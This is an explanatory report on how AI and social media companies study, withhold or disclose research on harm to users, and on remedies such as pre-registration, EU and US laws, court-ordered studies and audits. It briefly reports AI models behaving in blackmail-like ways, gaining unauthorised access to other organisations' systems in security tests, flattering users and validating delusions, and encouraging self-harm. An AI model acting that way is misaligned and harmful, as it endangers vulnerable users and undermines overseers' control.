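OpenAI now uses software to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but it also needs people to judge the results. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a late 2026 Pulitzer Center investigation, describes a tiny team that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One former member used to feel that her job was reading people's diaries.

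A shortage of staff explains this case better than any of the others. With too few people to read conversations, a company responds slowly to individual users in danger. But it can still estimate how many such users there are, since that takes only software and a modest sample. OpenAI also chose the size of the team. It had hired thousands of people since ChatGPT's launch, many of them from technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen.

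Another former OpenAI employee, Tim Marple, directly blamed concern about reputation. Marple, who had worked on the company's investigations team, commented after a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had known for months about violent ideas the suspect had expressed to ChatGPT, but it contacted the police only after the attack. The Decoder reported that, by OpenAI's own account, it would have contacted them earlier only if it had seen a credible, immediate threat of serious injury. Marple thought the police should make such judgements. He also said OpenAI was reluctant to reveal many of its disturbing findings for fear of shifting the wider debate about AI safety, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026).

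Marple had worked on the relevant team and gave his name, so his statement is the most direct evidence of a reputational motive. But it is one person's interpretation of his employer's reasons, and it concerned a threat to other people rather than harm to users. OpenAI's October estimates are also evidence against a general policy of hiding disturbing findings, although the company published them only after months of bad press.

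### How much rests on one company

Almost all of these reports concern OpenAI, and some are better supported than others. Turley described part of the story of HH on the record, and OpenAI's own explanation from May 2025 agrees with his account on the main points. The reasons for dropping the break prompts come from three unnamed employees, and the account of the economic research comes from four. These people may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether they saw the whole decision or had grievances. More people may insist on anonymity in future. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information, and they write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

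Much less is known about other developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same week as Hitzig. He wrote that it was hard to make sure the organisation's values really guided its actions, but ABC15 reports no claim that Anthropic blocked a study. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI recognised an urgent need for one. For Google, the best evidence of interference is the 2020 reporting on reviews of "sensitive" research, which predates its current chatbot.

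These reports don't show that OpenAI withholds more than its rivals. OpenAI has the best-known chatbot, many former employees who talk to reporters, and a study whose publication its staff disputed, all of which make such reports more likely. A company that never studied its users would have no findings for employees to argue about publishing or to leak.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus, which does not depend on anonymous sources. The company has a strong reason to be thorough, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk it left out.

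Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that about 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe events that could harm the company's "reputation and brand", business or finances. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The section discloses that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

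These admissions are embarrassing, but they are about what models do. Press coverage of the filing focused on catastrophe, politics and the cost of computing, and included little about users' wellbeing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "significant reputational harm", but it refers to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, not to its research. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone other than investors.

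A prospectus covering Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, similarly warned that its brashness and its ability to create exploitative images could cause "reputational damage" and a backlash from users or advertisers, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would be investors about AI backlash*. That warning is also about a product's output. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report on how it manages risk, lists reputational risk as a separate category, beside compliance, security and operational risk. So OpenAI formally weighs threats to its reputation, as most large companies do, but the category alone does not show whether it does so for research on users.

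Risk statements of this kind are a poor guide to what a company has found. Finch could warn investors that its chatbot "may affect some users' relationships" whether it had never run its trial or had run it and left the report unpublished.

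## Outside researchers and promises to publish in advance

Finch could remove that doubt by announcing its trial before it began and promising to publish the result, whatever it was. Meta made similar promises to outside academics in 2020. It mostly kept them, and one of the findings was adverse, but the company still controlled the data.

### How a company can bind itself

The simplest method is pre-registration, in which researchers publish a study's questions and planned analysis before they have the results. Readers can then check whether the researchers left out an outcome or switched to a more convenient test. Outsiders also learn from the plan that the study exists, which in Dye's model makes a bad result harder to withhold. But registration does not oblige anyone to publish, so it discourages withholding only if somebody notices that the paper never came out.

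A contract can give outside academics the final word on what a paper concludes. The company will usually want to check drafts for users' private information before publication, and without a deadline it could use that check to stall.

Academics who hope for another grant from the company may also be less critical of it, which is a reason to find funding elsewhere. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) suggest an independent agency that would collect money from platforms and decide which projects to support. Finally, a fixed publication date prevents a company from withholding an awkward result until the product has changed.

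The formula for Finch suggests when a company would agree to such terms. With the original numbers, Finch did not run the trial under an enforced duty to publish because it was worth −0.4. A voluntary promise also prevents Finch from hiding a bad result, but it can make a good result worth more because outsiders know that Finch could not have buried a bad one. If the promise raised G from 2 to 3, the trial would be worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (5 − 10) − 0.3 = 0.3, slightly more than the 0.2 Finch could expect from studying privately and hiding an adverse finding. But if Finch thought an adverse finding was as likely as a good one, the trial would be worth −1.3 under the same promise. Companies will therefore tend to make these promises about studies they expect to go well.

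### The 2020 election study

Before the US presidential election of 2020, Meta worked with academics from several universities on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. Some of the experiments changed people's feeds, and others paid people to stay off the platforms. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Changing the feed greatly altered what people saw but did not shift their political attitudes, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

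The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The academics said they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. Michael Wagner, a professor at the university, was an independent observer of the project.

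Wagner told Times Higher Education that the academics had no access to the raw data because they had declined to become temporary Meta employees in order to stay independent. Meta's own researchers checked the raw data and were co-authors of the papers, according to DataEthics' *Meta's Power Over Data Also Gives Meta Power Over Scientific Results*.

The project was due for release in the summer of 2021 but came out two years late. The lead researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that sorting and analysing the data took much longer than they had expected, and that the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 also extended the work. These reasons are believable, but a company that wanted to delay a paper could give similar ones.

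### An adverse finding that did appear

In April 2025 the project produced a result that Meta probably did not welcome. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compares people who stayed off one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the election with people who stayed off for only the first of those weeks. More than 35,000 users took part, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025).

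Allcott and colleagues found that people who gave up Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041. These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the exact middle past about two more people in every hundred. Because the comparison group had also quit for a week, the estimates cover only the five extra weeks and would miss any lasting benefit of the first. The study also took place in the weeks before a bitter election, when quitting social media may have helped more than usual.

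An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The Instagram pattern fits the concerns that the leaked slides raised about girls, but researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

The academics' right to publish probably helps explain why this result appeared, while Facebook never published the results of Project Mercury, its own deactivation study. Even so, the public waited four and a half years to learn how quitting had affected people's emotional state.

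### Independence by permission

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. But he concluded that the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta, and that other projects should not copy the arrangement. Meta had allowed the project, held all the data and supplied only certain kinds. Academics in that position can ask only for data they know about.

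Wagner also thought Meta's interests may have affected the order of the papers. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The reassuring results on political attitudes came out 21 months before the result on emotional state. Nobody has shown that Meta held back the later paper, but agreeing on the order in advance would have removed the suspicion.

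The academics' final say did not cover Meta's public statements. When the first papers appeared, Meta said they added to research finding little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. DataEthics reports that several of the academics disagreed with the interpretation offered by Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* accused Meta of "self-serving distortion" and argued that much of the press had followed the company's lead.

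Wagner and several of the researchers said Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Wagner also found Meta had mostly kept its promises. The academics do seem to have reached their own conclusions, but Meta had more influence over which data they could use, which results came out first and whether anyone could repeat the work.

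### Changes to Facebook during the study

It later emerged that Facebook had made significant changes to its algorithm during the study. Heiss and Freiling explain that the changes may have reduced polarising content, and that the study's authors acknowledged this could have affected their results.

An experiment that compares the usual feed with an alternative measures only the difference between them. If Facebook had temporarily made its usual feed calmer, the alternative would seem to make little difference, even if the feed normally polarised people. The deactivation result could have the same problem, since people might gain less from leaving a calmer Facebook.

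Heiss and Freiling do not blame the academics, who had taken precautions against Meta's influence. Random assignment still worked, so the results hold for the feed people had in those weeks, but they are weaker evidence about Facebook at other times, which is what most readers wanted to know about. Facebook may have had good reasons to change its feed around a tense election, but it could have given the academics a dated list of the changes for their first papers.

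### Undisclosed ties in leading journals

Academics can have ties to a company without joining a project like this one, and readers often don't find out. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and four related journals. They searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a link if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, an author had received money from one of the companies, worked there or collaborated with its employees.

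Of the articles, 49% had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and the journals disclosed none of those ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that only one article in five had no author, editor or reviewer with ties. This figure is less certain than the others because few reviewers reveal their names. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 named ones.

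A tie is not evidence that a result is wrong. The most common kind was past collaboration, and under the study's definition a paper written with a Microsoft researcher could count as a tie for a later article about Facebook. But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that the public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The study covers only prominent journals, and it can't show whether companies seek out successful academics or help make them successful.

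Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms work. They were about as common in mental health research as in the whole sample. The study therefore gives no sign that companies have steered academics towards or away from studying mental health, though it did not compare findings within that field.

### How control of data steers the questions

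A company that controls the data can influence research without editing the findings. For example, it can define "harmful content" narrowly and share only posts that fit the definition. Even honest researchers would then be unable to study the rest.

A developer can also choose which outside researchers to help. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how an industry can fund sincere researchers whose work already suits its interests, without interfering in that work. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing bad posts. Such research is useful, but it focuses on users' behaviour rather than the product's design. A chatbot developer could do the same by paying for studies of why lonely people seek out chatbots, while nobody studied whether the chatbot's memory feature made them lonelier.

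Companies can also withdraw access or fail to provide it. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* (Zenone, Kenworthy and Maani, 2022) recounts that in July 2021 Facebook removed the accounts of researchers who were collecting political advertisements, because its rules did not allow their method. An earlier partnership, Social Science One, began in 2018 and promised academics better access to the company's data, but they struggled from the start to get it. European law now requires very large platforms to open some of their data to approved researchers, but most academics elsewhere still have to ask companies for access.

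Pre-registration does little to solve these problems, because it comes after someone has chosen the question and the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that a company can test designs privately before registering a study. Finch could run five short pilots, find harm in four, and register a larger trial based on the fifth. Outsiders would think Finch had followed good practice unless it had to register the pilots too.

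### Studying chatbot users without the company

Few outside researchers have had access to a chatbot developer's logs, so some have asked users for their chat histories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some of the histories came through the Human Line Project, a support group that removed identifying details. The histories contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a Google model label them and checked a sample by hand.

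Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Affection may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to grow affectionate.

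These histories have an advantage over the developers' published counts because Moore and colleagues could follow one person through months of conversation, and journalists had confirmed some of what happened in participants' lives.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, covered more people in less detail. They analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had gathered through a form on its website, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners or others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusional beliefs, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Isolation appeared in 57% of all reports and job loss in 17%. Four reports described a death by suicide.

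Most of the people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. That fits the period when OpenAI's flattering models were in use, but Morrin and colleagues caution that it may reflect the growing number of users. The form also opened in August 2025, and people were probably more likely to report recent harm.

Neither study can show how common such harm is. Moore's team left out histories with no sign of delusions, so its finding that 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking applies only to people selected for having delusions. Nobody knows what share of affected people found the form used to collect the 185 reports. There were 1,850 cases if one in ten found it, but 1.85 million if only one in 10,000 did. Morrin and colleagues present their work as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

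The two studies also support each other less than they seem to. Both recruited through the same support group, whose chief executive is one of Morrin's co-authors, and some people may appear in both. Neither has a comparison group, so neither can show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

A developer could fill most of these gaps. It knows how many people used each version of its chatbot, including those who came to no harm, and it could survey a random sample of them about their wellbeing. Outsiders can survey random samples too, but they have to find the users first. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state and found that two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A survey like this can measure how common a preference is, but it can't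 identify which chatbot features encourage it.

### Research money from developers

Both teams disclosed financial links to OpenAI. Moore's team received a gift from OpenAI and free use of models from OpenAI and Google. Morrin and a co-author have OpenAI funding for other research on mental health, and they state that the company had no role in the study of the 185 reports. About two-thirds of those reports involved ChatGPT, and most of the conversations Moore's team studied were with an OpenAI model. Both teams still published findings that reflect badly on the company.

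The effect of funding usually becomes visible only across many studies, so two critical papers are not enough to show that such grants are harmless. Heiss and Freiling give the example of research on sugary drinks, where most industry-sponsored studies found no link with excess weight or diabetes, while nearly all independent studies found one. Heiss and Freiling also warn that even small gifts can make researchers feel indebted without realising it.

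Grants also don't give outside researchers the data they lack most. A psychologist funded by OpenAI but without access to its logs still has to recruit volunteers or rely on a support group. Access to data under a fair contract would often be more useful than a grant, and would do the company more harm if the findings were bad.

### The Chapel Hill meeting and shared reports of harm

Psychologists and civil society leaders met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that lawyers and parents also attended. The participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, including dependence, relationships and children's development, according to *A Million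 Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026). They also planned to share research infrastructure, keep a continually updated review of the evidence and help research teams find funding.

The coalition could make researchers less dependent on AI companies, but it has its own interests. Its founding partners include the campaign group Fairplay, and it has described its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". The Social Media Victims Law Center, which has filed lawsuits against OpenAI, also had a representative at the meeting. A group whose members campaign or sue over harm has a reason to find it, so pre-registration would be as useful for the coalition's studies as for a company's.

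Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. Drug companies already report suspected side effects to regulators. Moore's team would include borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm followed, because researchers could search them for early warning signs. They also want companies to publish the results of safety experiments whatever the outcome.

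People would have to check such records before anyone relied on them. When two members of Moore's team reviewed the model's labels, they confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. As with OpenAI's estimates, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of flagged messages among ordinary users. Researchers would also need to know how many people use each chatbot before comparing 500 reports about one with 50 about another. Each record would also be evidence of what the company knew, so its lawyers would have a reason to object.

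### What a developer could promise now

An AI developer could start by keeping a public register of all its studies of effects on users, including pilots. When it approved a study, it would list the question, the method, the number of participants and the date by which it would publish. The register would cost little and would not reveal any findings. It would prevent the company from quietly dropping a study that went badly, though its lawyers might respond by approving fewer studies.

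For the most sensitive subjects, such as dependence or suicide, the developer could sign a contract that gives outside academics the final say over the paper and lets the developer object only to the release of private information, perhaps within 30 days. To address the weaknesses of the election study, the contract could also require the developer to give the academics a list of the data it holds and a dated record of every change to the product during the research. If the publication date passed, the academics could publish whatever they had. Any statement by the developer about the results would include a summary written by the academics.

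Developers have tried parts of this in OpenAI's trial with MIT and Anthropic's August 2026 pilot. A developer could combine the two by letting outsiders choose the questions and registering the plan in advance, and any review would cover only privacy. It could also pay for the work through an independent fund, so that the academics would not depend on the company they were studying for their next grant.

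Academics could sue over a broken contract, but users probably could not sue Finch for leaving a study off a voluntary register. The developer would still decide which studies to propose, so it could publish everything it registered without ever registering a study of dependence.

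## Laws that require companies to study and report harm

A law could require Finch to run the study of dependence that it might otherwise never register. It could also require the company to disclose its findings or let outsiders investigate.

### Four duties

A duty to study requires a company to investigate how its product affects people, and a duty to report findings requires it to pass on what it learns. Incident reporting covers single events that the company learns about, such as a user's death. A duty to provide data lets outside researchers investigate questions that the company has not asked.

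| Duty | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Study effects on users | Nobody looked for harm | The company keeps the result private |
| Report findings | The company found harm and hid it | The company stops looking |
| Report incidents | Regulators learn of deaths from newspapers and lawsuits | Slow changes such as loneliness produce no incident to report |
| Give outsiders data | Only the company can investigate | The company never asked users how they were, so the data doesn't exist |

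A duty to report findings, without a duty to study, can discourage companies from looking for harm, as the theory of compulsory disclosure predicts. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires chemical companies to promptly tell the government about information suggesting a substantial risk. But it did not generally require them to test a chemical before selling it, so a company that had never studied a chemical would have had nothing to report. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

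Requiring companies both to study harm and to publish the results removes this reward. In the formula for Finch, an enforced duty to publish was enough to stop the company from running the trial, but adding a large enough fine for not studying would lead it to run the trial and publish the result.

Laws that require incident reporting give a company less reason to avoid learning about harm, because families, police and lawyers may tell it about a death anyway. But a company that doesn't search users' conversations for signs of danger will learn of fewer incidents.

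### The European duty to assess risks

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes nearest to imposing a duty to study harm. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design or use of their services. They must do this every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious negative consequences for a person's "physical and mental well-being" (quoted in Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The article does not prescribe a method, such as a trial or a survey.

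Companies send their assessments to regulators and must publish them. An independent auditor checks each company's compliance once a year, and the company has three months from receiving the audit report to publish it with the assessment. The company may black out confidential passages, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, says it must justify each redaction. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the published documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and describe a search tool that Tech Policy Press built to help people read them.

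The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its cases on well-being have so far mostly concerned TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users. It also said TikTok had disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. This information comes from usage logs, so TikTok could easily have obtained it.

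In November the European Commission said that TikTok's feed keeps recommending more of what a person watches, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Investigators said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them.

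Regulators can also fault a company for ignoring outside research. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many of them use its services. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) takes this to mean that companies can't rely on private judgements alone. If the Commission confirms that view, a company will gain less by avoiding a subject that outsiders have already studied.

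A company can also report a risk year after year without reducing it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, and that this risk had stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. This finding is preliminary too.

### Whether ChatGPT is covered

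On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations that follow, which include assessing effects on users' mental well-being, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The Commission reasoned that a chatbot that pulls live results from the internet works as a search engine, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). But a person who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users, and that it is unsettled whether the duties extend to ordinary chat.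 They think the duties could, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems".

If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could assess whether ChatGPT cites unreliable health websites and leave out whether people come to depend on it. Article 34 does not apply to companion apps with fewer than 45 million European users, even if those users are very attached to them.

The public may not see any of OpenAI's assessments until spring 2028. OpenAI must complete its first assessment by January 2027, but its first audit isn't due until about a year later, and it then has three months to publish. The Commission encourages companies to publish their first-year assessments but says they don't have to, so OpenAI's first may never become public.

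### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 of the same law lets researchers use data that is publicly accessible on these companies' services, or apply to a national regulator for approval to study data that isn't public. The second option matters far more for chatbots, because conversations are private.

A legal right to data is more dependable than a company's goodwill. X ended free access to its research tool for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its tool CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

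The legal route has started slowly. Regulators began taking applications on 28 October 2025 and had received 49 by 19 May 2026, which they were still assessing, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and waited about 80 working days for a rejection. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of seven criteria, including proof of data security and independence from commercial interests. Anyone who wants to read people's conversations with a chatbot should have to meet strict conditions, but few academics can plan a project around such an uncertain process.

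The Commission has enforced the right to public data more firmly. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and X is challenging the fine with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

From January 2027, approved researchers should be able to request data from OpenAI. If the Commission decides that the law covers ordinary chat, they could, for example, look for signs of dependence in OpenAI's logs. But they won't be able to run a trial, because they can't make OpenAI switch a feature off for half its users.

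### Incident reports under the AI Act

A separate European law, the AI Act of 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health, even if the AI caused them only indirectly.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that follows the code sends its first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

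These reports go to regulators, and neither the Act nor the code requires developers to publish them. They could help the AI Office notice that several deaths followed the same kind of conversation. They are less suited to detecting that a user has dropped one friend after another over a year, because there is no specific event to report. A developer must also decide, with advice from its lawyers, whether its model was "involved" in a suicide that had many causes.

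### American laws, orders and letters

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 34. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, comes closest to requiring regular reporting. As signed in October 2025, it covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish their procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. The office will post the data online. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

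Counting referrals gives operators an incentive to recognise fewer users at risk. Suppose that 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts in a year. If one chatbot recognises and refers 900 of them and the other only 300, the second chatbot's operator will report a third as many referrals, and its chatbot will look safer to a careless reader. The law limits this problem by requiring operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, but it doesn't require them to find out what happened to users afterwards.

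In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies must answer, but they don't have to run new studies. A company that has never measured these effects can say so, though it would be admitting this to a regulator.

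The answers go to the FTC, which may publish a report on them, though this can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replika, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked the companies to let independent auditors evaluate their models and publish the findings without company approval. They also asked them to handle reports of psychological harm much as they handle security breaches, including by notifying users who had been exposed to harmful replies. These requests go further than SB 243 but are not legally binding. The companies face pressure to comply because the attorneys general could sue, as many of them did with Meta.

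### What registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers have had to follow registration and reporting rules for much longer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

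The public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the later trials had named their main outcome in advance. Before that, researchers who had measured deaths, strokes and blood pressure could present whichever had improved as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found some support for this explanation of the lower success rate, because 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have succeeded about as often as the earlier ones.

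Other changes could also have contributed. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other possibilities, since the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. But nearly all the later trials were registered and nearly all the earlier ones were not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed. The fall from 57% to 8% is large enough that registration probably explains part of it.

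Getting sponsors to report results has proved harder. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the register, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and had reported them at all for 64%. The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but the researchers knew of no case where it had. Drug companies complied more often than universities, perhaps because they deal with the same regulator whenever they want a new drug approved.

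Unlike AI developers, drug companies usually have to test a new product on people before they can sell it, so they have to run trials whether or not they expect good results. A register of chatbot studies could make trials like OpenAI's with MIT more trustworthy, but it would not cause anyone to run a trial.

### Studies ordered by a court

Courts could require research where lawmakers have not. A person who sues over a product normally has to prove that it can cause the injury. If nobody has studied the question, the plaintiff may lose, so the company benefits from the lack of research. In *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), law professor Alexandra Lahav proposed that when too little is known about a product's dangers, a court could order the company to pay for the missing studies.

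DuPont agreed to something similar when it settled a lawsuit over PFOA in drinking water in West Virginia and Ohio. The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, and DuPont paid for their research. The researchers used data from about 69,000 people and by 2012 had found a probable link between the chemical and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had promised not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the researchers linked to it. In 2017, DuPont and a former subsidiary agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

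A court could similarly order Finch to pay for a trial of its memory feature, run by researchers whom both sides trusted. Other developers would then benefit less from not knowing whether their products cause harm, since they could no longer expect a lack of evidence to end a lawsuit. But a judge can't order anything until somebody is hurt and sues. The PFOA panel took about seven years, and a chatbot can change several times in a single year, so a court would have to ask about features that developers are likely to keep, such as memory or voice, and set a deadline for an answer.

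In its August 2026 settlement, Meta also agreed to create a foundation that pays for research. Unlike Meta's settlement, the PFOA settlement specified what would happen after an adverse finding.

### Outside audits

An auditor could check a developer's work every year without waiting for a lawsuit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts examine leading AI companies, with access to staff, internal records and other non-public material. The risks they want auditors to cover include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

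Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI company could provide. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

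If Finch advertised that its memory feature made people less lonely, an auditor could ask for the evidence and find the March report. The auditor would have much less to examine if Finch had made no claims and run no trial. Checking a developer against best practice helps only once the industry accepts that developers should study their users. Audits would therefore be most useful alongside a duty to study users.

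Auditors also need independence from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want contract terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways to pay for audits, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits, but these audits did not prevent the weaknesses that the Commission alleges in TikTok's and Meta's assessments.

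### Whether companies would run weak studies

The main objection to requiring companies to study harm is that they will do the least they can. Finch could satisfy a vague rule with a trial of 400 users, split into two equal groups. If memory raises the share of users with nobody to confide in from 10% to 12%, a trial that small has only about a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Finch could then announce that it had found no significant evidence of harm, which might leave users worse informed than if it had run no trial.

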